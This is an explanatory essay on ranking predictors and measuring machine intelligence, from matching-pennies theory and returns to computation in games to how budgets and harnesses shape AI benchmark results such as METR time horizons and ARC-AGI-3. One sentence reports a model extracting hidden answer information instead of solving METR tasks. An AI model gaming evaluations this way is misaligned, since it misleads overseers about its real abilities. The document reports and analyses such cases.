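| ω | n |
| ω + 1 | n + 1 |
| ω·2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |
| ω^ω | nⁿ |

A predictor that copes with all running times below 2ⁿ, but not all those below nⁿ, scores ω^ω. This is above ω, ω², ω³ and every other finite power of ω, so ordinals can rank a predictor above an infinite series of increasing scores.

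Each new level of the fast-growing hierarchy applies the previous function n times instead of adding 1 to it. The first three functions are n + 1, 2n and n·2ⁿ. This hierarchy extends to much more powerful predictors before it runs out, but distinguishes less finely between weaker ones. Both hierarchies involve choices that become harder to justify for larger ordinals, and different choices can drastically change the functions. This resembles the problem of the reference machine. Ordering predictors by which evaders they learn avoids these choices, but leaves many pairs of predictors unranked.

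Hyperreal numbers can compare any two growth rates, including those of two functions that keep overtaking each other. One function counts as growing faster if the set of whole numbers n at which it is larger is big enough, and a free ultrafilter specifies which sets are big enough. Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of one, so the hyperreal version is potentially useful for proofs but not for tests.

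### Programs that may never answer

David Dowe independently arrived at the same idea as Scriven. In one version, an avoider tries to make the next number in a sequence one larger than the best available inference predicts. Dowe called this puzzle the elusive model paradox. If the best inference method worked out this rule, it would predict the next number correctly, but the rule makes that prediction wrong. The solution again involves the halting problem, because no program can always complete the calculation the rule requires.

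Brand and Dowe return to the two-player contest and ask who has the advantage. They first require every program to produce a bit in every round. Each player may choose a program at random, with any probabilities, but must keep it for the whole game. They prove that this game has no equilibrium: whatever strategies the players choose, at least one could do better by switching while the other does not.

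Suppose the evader chooses among infinitely many programs, but the first 1,000 have a combined probability of 99 per cent. The pursuer can store those 1,000 and imitate them one at a time, moving to the next after each loss. If the evader has chosen one of them, the pursuer loses fewer than 1,000 rounds and wins all the others, so its expected payoff is at least 0.99. But once the pursuer's strategy is fixed, the evader can do the same to it, so each player wants to choose second.

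The result changes if programs may run forever without answering and the rules count no answer as 0. The pursuer then has one program that wins all but a finite number of rounds against every evader. It imitates the first program on a list of all programs and moves to the next one after each loss. If the program it is imitating never answers in a round, the pursuer never answers either, and both bits count as 0.

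An evader that simulates this pursuer can't escape. Once the pursuer reaches the evader's program on its list, each simulates the other forever. Lewis and Richardson ruled out this endless calculation, but here the rules give both players a 0, so the bits match and the pursuer wins. To win, the evader would have to play 1 when the pursuer never answers, and no program can always detect that.

Brand and Dowe's pursuer is a deterministic program that no other program can beat in the long run, so the claim that no such program exists holds only if programs must always answer, as they must in every real test. If programs were allowed never to answer, a referee could never hold a match, because however long a program had been silent, it might still answer with a 1.

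### Matching a whole class by leaving it

Even among programs that always answer, one predictor can do practically as well as every member of a very large class. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs such a predictor for the primitive recursive predictors, a class that contains every predictor with a fixed amount of memory and many that use much more. All programs in this class always stop, and a computer can list them.

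Leshem's superpredictor uses a weighted version of the voting method. It states a probability that the next bit will be 1, rather than choosing a bit, and this probability is the weighted average of the listed predictors' probabilities. It adds a new predictor at the start, after 1 round, after 3, after 7 and so on, so it only has to run a finite number at any time. If the sixth predictor on the list turns out to be the best, Leshem's formula implies that the superpredictor is expected to make at most about 3,040 more errors over a million rounds than that predictor would have made on the same bits. The difference per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

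The superpredictor can also do far better than any single primitive recursive predictor. For each one, Leshem finds a random source on which that predictor is wrong 99 per cent of the time in the long run and the superpredictor only 1 per cent. The source depends on the predictor, because the superpredictor can't do much better than all of them on a sequence that one of them predicts almost perfectly.

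The evader argument shows that a superpredictor for this class can't belong to the class. If it did, the evader's sequence would also be primitive recursive, since flipping a bit is an easy operation. The class would then include a program that outputs this sequence and never makes a mistake, while the superpredictor would be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

No computable superpredictor exists for the class of all programs that always answer. For any computable predictor, including one that states probabilities, Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which it errs at least a third of the time on average, although another program predicts every bit correctly. The superpredictor is therefore better described as superior to primitive recursive prediction than as simply superior. It is also impractical, because primitive recursive programs can take astronomically long to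 run. Leshem notes that the same method works for more limited classes, such as programs with a fixed limit on time or memory.

### Does tossing coins help?

If A predicts each bit by tossing a fair coin, an evader with a complete copy of A's program still wins only half the rounds, because the copy doesn't reveal future tosses. A has to keep tossing throughout the game, because if it only picks a program at random at the start, the opponent can still learn that program, as Brand and Dowe's result shows.

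But to beat a weak opponent, A has to favour one bit, which a simulating evader can exploit. If A predicts 1 with a probability of 0.9, the evader calculates this probability and plays 0, so A wins only 10 per cent of such rounds. Legg's evader chooses whichever bit A is less likely to predict, so A can't win significantly more than half the rounds on average. Randomness can keep A from losing every round, but it can't give A an advantage over an evader with enough resources to simulate it.

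A can still combine the safety of coin tosses with the ability to exploit weaker opponents. Leshem's class includes a predictor that gives every bit a probability of one-half. Because the superpredictor does practically as well as every member of the class, it can't lose more than about half the rounds in the long run against any opponent that can't see its tosses in advance. It also learns to predict any sequence produced by a primitive recursive rule, so its share of wins against such a sequence approaches 1.

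In matching pennies, therefore, a computable agent with access to real randomness can be practically unbeatable and also beat a huge class of opponents. It is still not superior to every opponent, because it only breaks even against one that tosses fair coins. The guarantee also requires the randomness to be real. Many programs generate their "random" bits with a deterministic formula from a starting number called a seed, and an opponent that knows the formula and the seed can calculate the tosses in advance and win every round.

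## Where extra computation stops helping

In matching pennies, an opponent O that tosses a fair coin in every round needs only a few instructions and a source of real randomness, yet no budget is large enough to beat it. Suppose the agent tested, A, is the player who wins when the bits match, and plays 1 with probability q. O's bit is equally likely to match a 1 or a 0, so A's chance of winning the round is

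q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2,

whatever q is, even if A chooses it after studying O's program and every earlier round. Luck can still put A ahead in a short match. Over 100 rounds A has about a 3 per cent chance of winning at least 60, and so does a player who always plays 1.

The coin-tosser is not intelligent, because it ignores everything that happens in the game. Against an opponent that plays 0 in every round, it only breaks even, although almost any learning program would soon win every round. Its safety comes from the game rather than from skill. On a 9×9 Hex board, by contrast, Jones puts random play about 2,000 Elo points below perfect play. By the usual formula, a random player would beat a perfect one about once in 100,000 games.

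In some games, a player needs both randomness and a lot of computation to be hard to beat. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, study Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board and a predictable player is easy to exploit. Their program, Obscuro, samples positions that fit what it has seen, calculates an approximate equilibrium for them to find at most three moves worth randomising between, and then picks one of those at random. It scored 85.1 per cent in 1,000 games against the previous best program.

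Being unbeatable isn't enough to define superintelligence, because a coin-tosser is unbeatable too. If a tester raises A's computation budget and A's score against O stays at one-half, the tester can't conclude that O is clever. O may be playing perfectly or tossing coins, or A's method may have stopped improving. Matches between O and weak players would expose a coin-tosser, because it would score one-half against them too.

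### Four ceilings

Extra computation can stop helping because A already plays perfectly. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter imagines a world that contains only noughts and crosses. The game has an optimal strategy, and no behaviour in that world could be more intelligent than following it, however fast the computers become. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so any computer can check them all, and a faster one would only make the same moves sooner.

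In chess, extra computation can keep helping for a long time because perfect play is so far out of reach. Hutter calls searching every line to the end of the game infeasible in our universe, then allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. But the amount of computation required matters. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in practically every domain except toy ones, and they include chess among the failures. Progress has come from more efficient search, such as programs that estimate a position's value without playing it out.

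Missing information also limits what extra computation can do. The coin-tosser is the purest example, because the next toss hasn't happened yet when A has to choose. In Fog of War chess, the number of positions that fit what a player has seen can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink again within a few moves. More computation can help the player find a better move given that uncertainty, but only a new observation can reveal where the hidden pieces are.

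Physics also limits computation itself. Genewein and colleagues mention Bremermann's limit, a maximum computation speed of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. At that speed, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 8 × 10^74 bits per second. Suppose A plays matching pennies by the voting method, and O may be any deterministic program of up to 500 bits that takes up to 1,000 steps per round. O is beatable in theory, but A would need about 6.5 × 10^153 steps for the first round. Even if each step processed only one bit, the Earth-mass computer would need more than 10^71 years.

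Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The last column below matches them to the four ceilings.

| Limit | Example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy | Physical limits on computation |
| Real time | Some experiments on organisms or economies have to run because no simulation is precise enough | Missing information |
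| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | None |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | Missing information |
| Complexity theory | Some problems may take too many steps in the worst case | Perfect play too costly |
| Logic | No program can solve the halting problem | None |

Two rows have no counterpart among the ceilings. The limit on physical manipulation restricts what a machine can do with an answer, not whether it can find one. The halting problem is harder than perfect chess because no finite amount of computation would be enough to solve it in general. The table lists obstacles, so it leaves out perfect play in noughts and crosses, which is already solved.

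These limits are real, but we can infer little from them about how capable a machine could become. Genewein and colleagues note that the bounds from complexity theory often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions often do well with far less computation. They also concede that the list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems.

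### Measured returns to computation

Jones chose Hex partly because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. The program MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which provides a fixed opponent at the highest possible level. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had each pair play 1,024 games, and set the rating of perfect play to zero.

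Programs with very little training played no better than at random. Once they began to improve, their best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until it levelled off near zero. The best programs broke even with MoHex over 128 games, so their play was perfect or very nearly perfect. Reaching this level on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. Each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

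Jones also varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes, and again the ratings rose and then levelled off. He found that a program with ten times as much training needed only one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength. A program that needed 450 nodes per move could therefore manage with 30 after ten times as much training, and with 2 after a hundred times as much. Beyond that, more training can save almost no search, because a search can't have fewer than one node. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. His explanation for the result is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

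Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of Elo points, A's expected score against O is

E = 1 / (1 + (C_O/C_A)^α),

where C_A and C_O are the amounts of computation used to train them, and α is the number of points per tenfold increase divided by 400. Neumann and Gros measured an α of 0.55 in both of their games. Jones's 500 points correspond to 1.25. The formula then predicts these scores:

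| A's training computation relative to O's | Connect Four and Pentago | Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10 times | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 0.93 | 0.997 |

The last tenfold increase adds as many Elo points as the one before but much less to the score, because a score can't exceed 1. The formula stops working when the players get close to perfect play. If O plays perfectly, A's score approaches one-half instead of 1. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, and adding neurons hardly helped after that.

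Chess is a harder case because nobody has a perfect opponent to compare programs with. Braun tested one trained program with different amounts of search. For each amount, the rating below comes from the version of Stockfish 13 that the program scored closest to 50% against.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
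| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Increasing the search from 10,000 to 100,000 searches raised the program's score from 0.52 to 0.70 against the same fixed opponent, Stockfish at 100,000 nodes per move. The returns clearly diminish after 1,000 searches. It is uncertain whether they were still diminishing at the end, because each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the measured gains of 189 and 137 points are compatible with equal gains. The program also ran more searches in parallel at the higher settings, which can make them less effective.

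Braun's program levelled off well short of perfect chess, since Stockfish 13 reaches a rating roughly 400 points higher with enough nodes. More training didn't close the gap either. During another 9.2 hours of training, Braun measured the program's rating 28 times at 64 searches per move, and the second 14 measurements averaged only 3 points higher than the first 14. He suggests that a larger network or deeper searches during training might help. A program can therefore stop improving because of its own design, even when much stronger play is possible.

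*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself, was also much stronger with search than without it. But more search may not repair a particular weakness, since KataGo lost games to the adversary even with ten million visits per move.

For language models, one way to use more computation is to let the model attempt a problem many times and have a checker pick out a correct answer. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, report that the success rate after k attempts often fits the formula

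log(success rate) ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are negative. With invented values of a = −1.6 and b = −0.5, a model would solve 20 per cent of the problems with one attempt, 60 per cent with ten, 85 per cent with a hundred and 95 per cent with a thousand. The limit of 100 per cent makes diminishing returns inevitable on such a test. Fogelson and colleagues also cite sharply diminishing returns on a measure with no such limit, the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

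### Do small differences near a ceiling matter?

Hutter considers a series of chess programs with intelligences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. Progress seems to slow along the series. But if intelligence is measured by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an increase of 0.001 should count as a tiny improvement. Yet he also suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, the top of the universal scale, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive or hold power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides who wins the whole prize, but admits the analogy is weak.

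A theorem by Fogelson and colleagues supports the view that agents near a ceiling are practically equal. It concerns two developers whose computation grows exponentially, one much faster than the other. On any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as computation increases, the gap between their scores may widen at first but eventually shrinks towards zero, because both approach the same limit. For example, a supercomputer is hardly better than a cheap smartphone at beating people at chess, since the phone can already defeat the world champion.

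A small gap on one measure can be a large gap on another. Suppose two programs win 99 and 99.9 per cent of their games against the same opponent, with no draws. Their win rates differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. If Elo's model holds, the second program is 400 points stronger and would win about 91 per cent of games against the first. Hutter's alternative scale gives them scores of 100 and 1,000, which reflects this difference much better than the original scale. Both programs are near the maximum score only because their opponent is weak. Fogelson and colleagues therefore argue that one has to decide which differences matter before choosing a measure.

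When perfect play sets the ceiling, no change of scale can make one perfect player beat another, and two almost perfect players are nearly equal when they play each other. In a game without draws, a player with a lead of 10 Elo points wins about 51.4 per cent of the time. That player has only about a 57 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 games, but about a 99.8 per cent chance after 10,000.

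The tiny advantage Hutter describes can be decisive if agents compete many times and the gains add up, or if the result depends on their ranking and involves hardly any luck. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model scores highest, however small its lead. If luck plays a large part and the agents meet only once, a tiny advantage is worth very little, even when the prize is enormous. Hutter doesn't say which kind of contest he expects between agents close to AIXI, so he is raising a possibility rather than predicting that a tiny advantage will be decisive.

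How close people already are to the upper bound of intelligence also matters. Hutter doubts that they are near it but says he can't rule it out. If they were, machines with enormous amounts of computation might be more intelligent than people without being incomprehensible to them. The gap probably differs between tasks, since a careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, while the best human chess player loses to a program running on a phone.

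## How test budgets change claims about current AI

In chess and Hex, testers can measure how a program's rating rises as they give it more computation. Research has no such ratings, but a 2024 experiment found that the winner in research tasks can also depend on the budget. For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven open-ended machine learning problems. One problem was to make code run faster on a graphics processor.

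With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The curves crossed, as they did for the quick guesser and the slow, thorough agent. Someone who saw only the two-hour results could have called the agents superhuman at this work.

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This speed presumably explains their early lead, since a person needs much of the first two hours to understand the problem. Each expert's attempt lasted eight hours, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best of four attempts. The agents also divided their time among separate attempts, so the longer budgets gave both sides more tries as well as more time.

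### Measuring tasks in human hours

The RE-Bench agents ran on models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. METR has since added the RE-Bench problems to a larger collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 110 minutes.

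METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time T is

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 33 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

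For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They start each task with little background knowledge, as a new employee would. METR uses the same human times for every model it tests.

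METR does not hold the model's resources fixed in the same way. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, but METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also chooses the software around each model separately. METR doesn't report exactly how long agents take, because this varies greatly with the company running the model. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. It does not mean the model worked for 16 hours or would beat an expert in a 16-hour contest.

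In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks were that long. When METR (2026) expanded the collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate falls to one-half only at some greater task length, and the estimate of that length depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve.

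The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting them might lower the 50 per cent horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. The same correction would lower a measured horizon of 16 hours to about 11, with a possible range of 6 to 16. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but hardly changes how fast they are growing.

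Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the answers instead of solving the task. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR measured. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by using a computer by sight. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed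 new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

OpenAI's agents complete its own research tasks much less often than METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Since the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon on this work was probably under four hours.

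Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the horizon as a measure of research in general, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much of the work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project.

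### One model with two scores

Scores differed even more sharply in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an AI system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's newest model at the time. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

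With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score with this harness cost \$18,817, compared with \$26,098 for its best score with the Standard harness.

A larger budget in dollars therefore can't explain the higher score. The most expensive of Astra's twelve runs, which used the Standard harness and no reasoning, cost \$49,791 and scored only 35.2 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even without reasoning, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. A tester who limited only the money would have missed the most important resource, the ability to reuse earlier work.

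The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9 per cent from a different harness, and TNW admits that it did the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the missing memory in July.

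Strands Agents, which develops its own harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. If that claim is right and the games were equally hard, Opus 5 and Astra score almost the same when each has a suitable harness, even though one scores twice as high as the other on the standard test.

People can solve all the games. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, using as a baseline the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player, but it doesn't show that Astra was better than the best players. With the Standard harness, its score was far from perfect.

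### Two, five or seventeen problems

Mathematicians have worked for decades on questions Paul Erdős posed, and many remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of AI models on 68 conjectures, most of them Erdős's and all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

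Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of \$300 and 72 hours and no human help. Astra solved two conjectures, and the others, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software. It solved five across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cheapest solution | Time for that solution |
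|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | \$405 | 27 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | \$47 | 5 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | \$154 | 8 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | \$363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | \$617 | 41 hours |

Astra solved each of the five problems at least once in well under 72 hours, so the time limit excluded none of them, but the \$300 limit excluded three. The official run solved two problems at a cost of roughly \$20,000, while all the attempts together solved five and cost more than \$220,000.

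A lower limit would also have changed the result. Astra's two official solutions cost \$218 and \$247, so if Adamczewski and Bloom had stopped every attempt at \$200, all five models would have tied at zero. But Astra could see how much of its budget was left, so it might have worked differently with a smaller one.

Even a \$300 limit depends on the prices used to count spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high. Astra disproved problem 1 within the limit by the software's count, but the attempt cost \$405 at the actual prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed the result from the score. If Astra's prices had been 26 per cent lower, the same computation would have counted as a success.

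Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the figure of five is not a benchmark score because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. Its web page tracking the problems, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, and the list also includes any solutions by people working without AI.

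Astra achieved two of 68 on one try for \$300, and five of 68 when researchers spent much more and tried repeatedly. The whole world had achieved 17 of 68 by a certain date. Only the first figure allows a fair comparison with the other four models.

### What should testers hold equal?

A tester comparing a machine with people, or with another machine, has to decide which resources to hold equal. Equal clock time favours systems that are fast or can run as many copies at once. In RE-Bench, the agents did better than the human experts when time was short, but the experts did better when they had more time.

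Equal budgets favour whichever competitor is cheaper, as with Chojecki's price caps. ARC Prize paid its participants \$115 for 90 minutes, or about \$77 an hour. At that rate, \$300 would pay a mathematician for less than four hours on an Erdős problem, and nobody would expect a solution in that time. The \$220,000 that paid for all of Astra's attempts would cover about 42 hours on each of the 68 problems, which still isn't much for questions that have resisted specialists for decades. A contest with equal budgets would therefore strongly favour Astra.

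The result reverses if the tester counts only the energy a brain uses. ARC Prize estimates that a brain runs on 20 watts and prices electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, \$300 would run a mathematician's brain for about eight and a half years. Anyone claiming that a machine is cheaper than a person therefore has to state what the person's cost includes.

Counting computation steps is a better way to compare two machines than counting costs, because prices can change while the number of steps stays the same. It favours programs that need few steps to reach a good answer. If testers count only the steps taken during the test, it also favours systems whose training used a lot of computation, as in Hex. The method is of little use for comparing machines with people, because there is no agreed way to convert a person's thinking into computation steps.

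The number of attempts matters most for a system whose results vary. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. A model that always solves the problem gains nothing from trying again. Allowing many attempts therefore favours the less reliable system, provided that correct answers can be recognised with little effort. Lean can check proofs automatically, but METR's staff had to judge the tests that models designed, so every further attempt would have taken more of their time. People remember their earlier attempts, so several independent human attempts require several people.

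Equal tools can mean identical tools or equally suitable ones. Identical tools favour systems that need little support, while letting each company supply its own favours companies that have built good ones. ARC Prize's human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. When Astra could write and run code in another harness, it wrote its own search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. However, people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, although the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other.

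### The highest budget or the same budget

There is a good case for using the highest budget the tester can afford when testing what a system can do. Astra disproved problem 1 for \$405, so a failure at \$300 doesn't show that it could not. A company or a criminal who spends more than the tester may get results the tester never saw, and a result that is expensive today may soon be cheap. Failures are also more informative when the budget is larger. Astra failed at 56 other Erdős problems in 172 attempts, which is better evidence of its limits than one attempt at each would have been.

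But the largest available budget depends on the tester. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used five tasks. Anthropic could presumably have tested it for longer. When each company chooses its own budget, the best score may only show who spent the most or tried most often. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes in AI mathematics but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

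Matched budgets avoid this problem. If two models make one attempt each with the same money, tools and time, the difference in their scores is much more likely to come from the models. But somebody has to choose the budget, and any single choice can favour one model. The Decoder describes this dispute over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the technical setup around a model as well as the model itself, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both are right, but about different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both setups.

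Unequal budgets sometimes do little to distort a comparison. OpenAI says that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. A system that scores higher on a smaller budget would normally still lead if the budgets were equal. The difference in tasks is a bigger concern. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

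To show that a system *can* do something, testers should give it the largest budget they can. Showing that it is *better* than something else requires matched budgets or a difference that clearly disadvantages the system. DeepMind's human threshold uses such a difference, giving the people ten years and tens of thousands of colleagues. Where possible, testers should report scores at several budgets, as RE-Bench did, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

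### Rewriting a claim

If a company announced only that "system X is superintelligent at research", no result could refute the claim, because the company would not have specified which people X is being compared with, on which tasks, or under what conditions.

"Research" needs narrowing first. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 per cent of the time, but at writing code for running finished models only 25 per cent of the time. A test made up equally of these two tasks would give a success rate of 52 per cent, and one with nine monitoring tasks for every coding task would give about 74 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that solving a problem is different from finding one worth solving, which is often the harder part of mathematics. The company might therefore claim only this:

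> In December 2026, version 1 of X completes at least 90 per cent of a set of machine learning research tasks with stated goals, and teams of three researchers complete at most 50 per cent. An independent body wrote the tasks after X's training ended and draws 100 at random for the test. X gets one attempt per task, \$5,000 at current prices, 72 hours and no human help. Team members have at least five years' experience in the field. Each team gets one attempt, two working weeks and \$5,000 for computing, in addition to pay. Both sides have the same papers and programming tools. Referees judge whether each solution meets the goal without knowing who produced it. Solutions that exploit faults in the test count as failures.

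The figures of 90 and 50 per cent are arbitrary, but a company has to choose its figures before the test. The budgets deliberately favour the people, who get more time and, once their pay is included, more money. This would make a win for X more convincing.

If X completed 80 of the 100 tasks, the claim would be refuted. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so X's true success rate would almost certainly be below 90 per cent. The claim would also be refuted if the teams completed 65 (with a margin of about 9 points), even if X completed all 100. X would still be better than the teams, but by less than the company claimed. If X completed 86, a true rate of 90 per cent would lie within the margin of error, so the result would be inconclusive and the referees would need more tasks.

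If X failed with a budget of \$50 or lost to thirty researchers who had a year, that would not count against the claim. A victory would not support broader claims, such as one about choosing research topics or about mathematics. OpenAI's agents completed only 35 per cent of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Unless the tasks in the test were much easier, those agents would have fallen far short of the 90 per cent that the claim requires.
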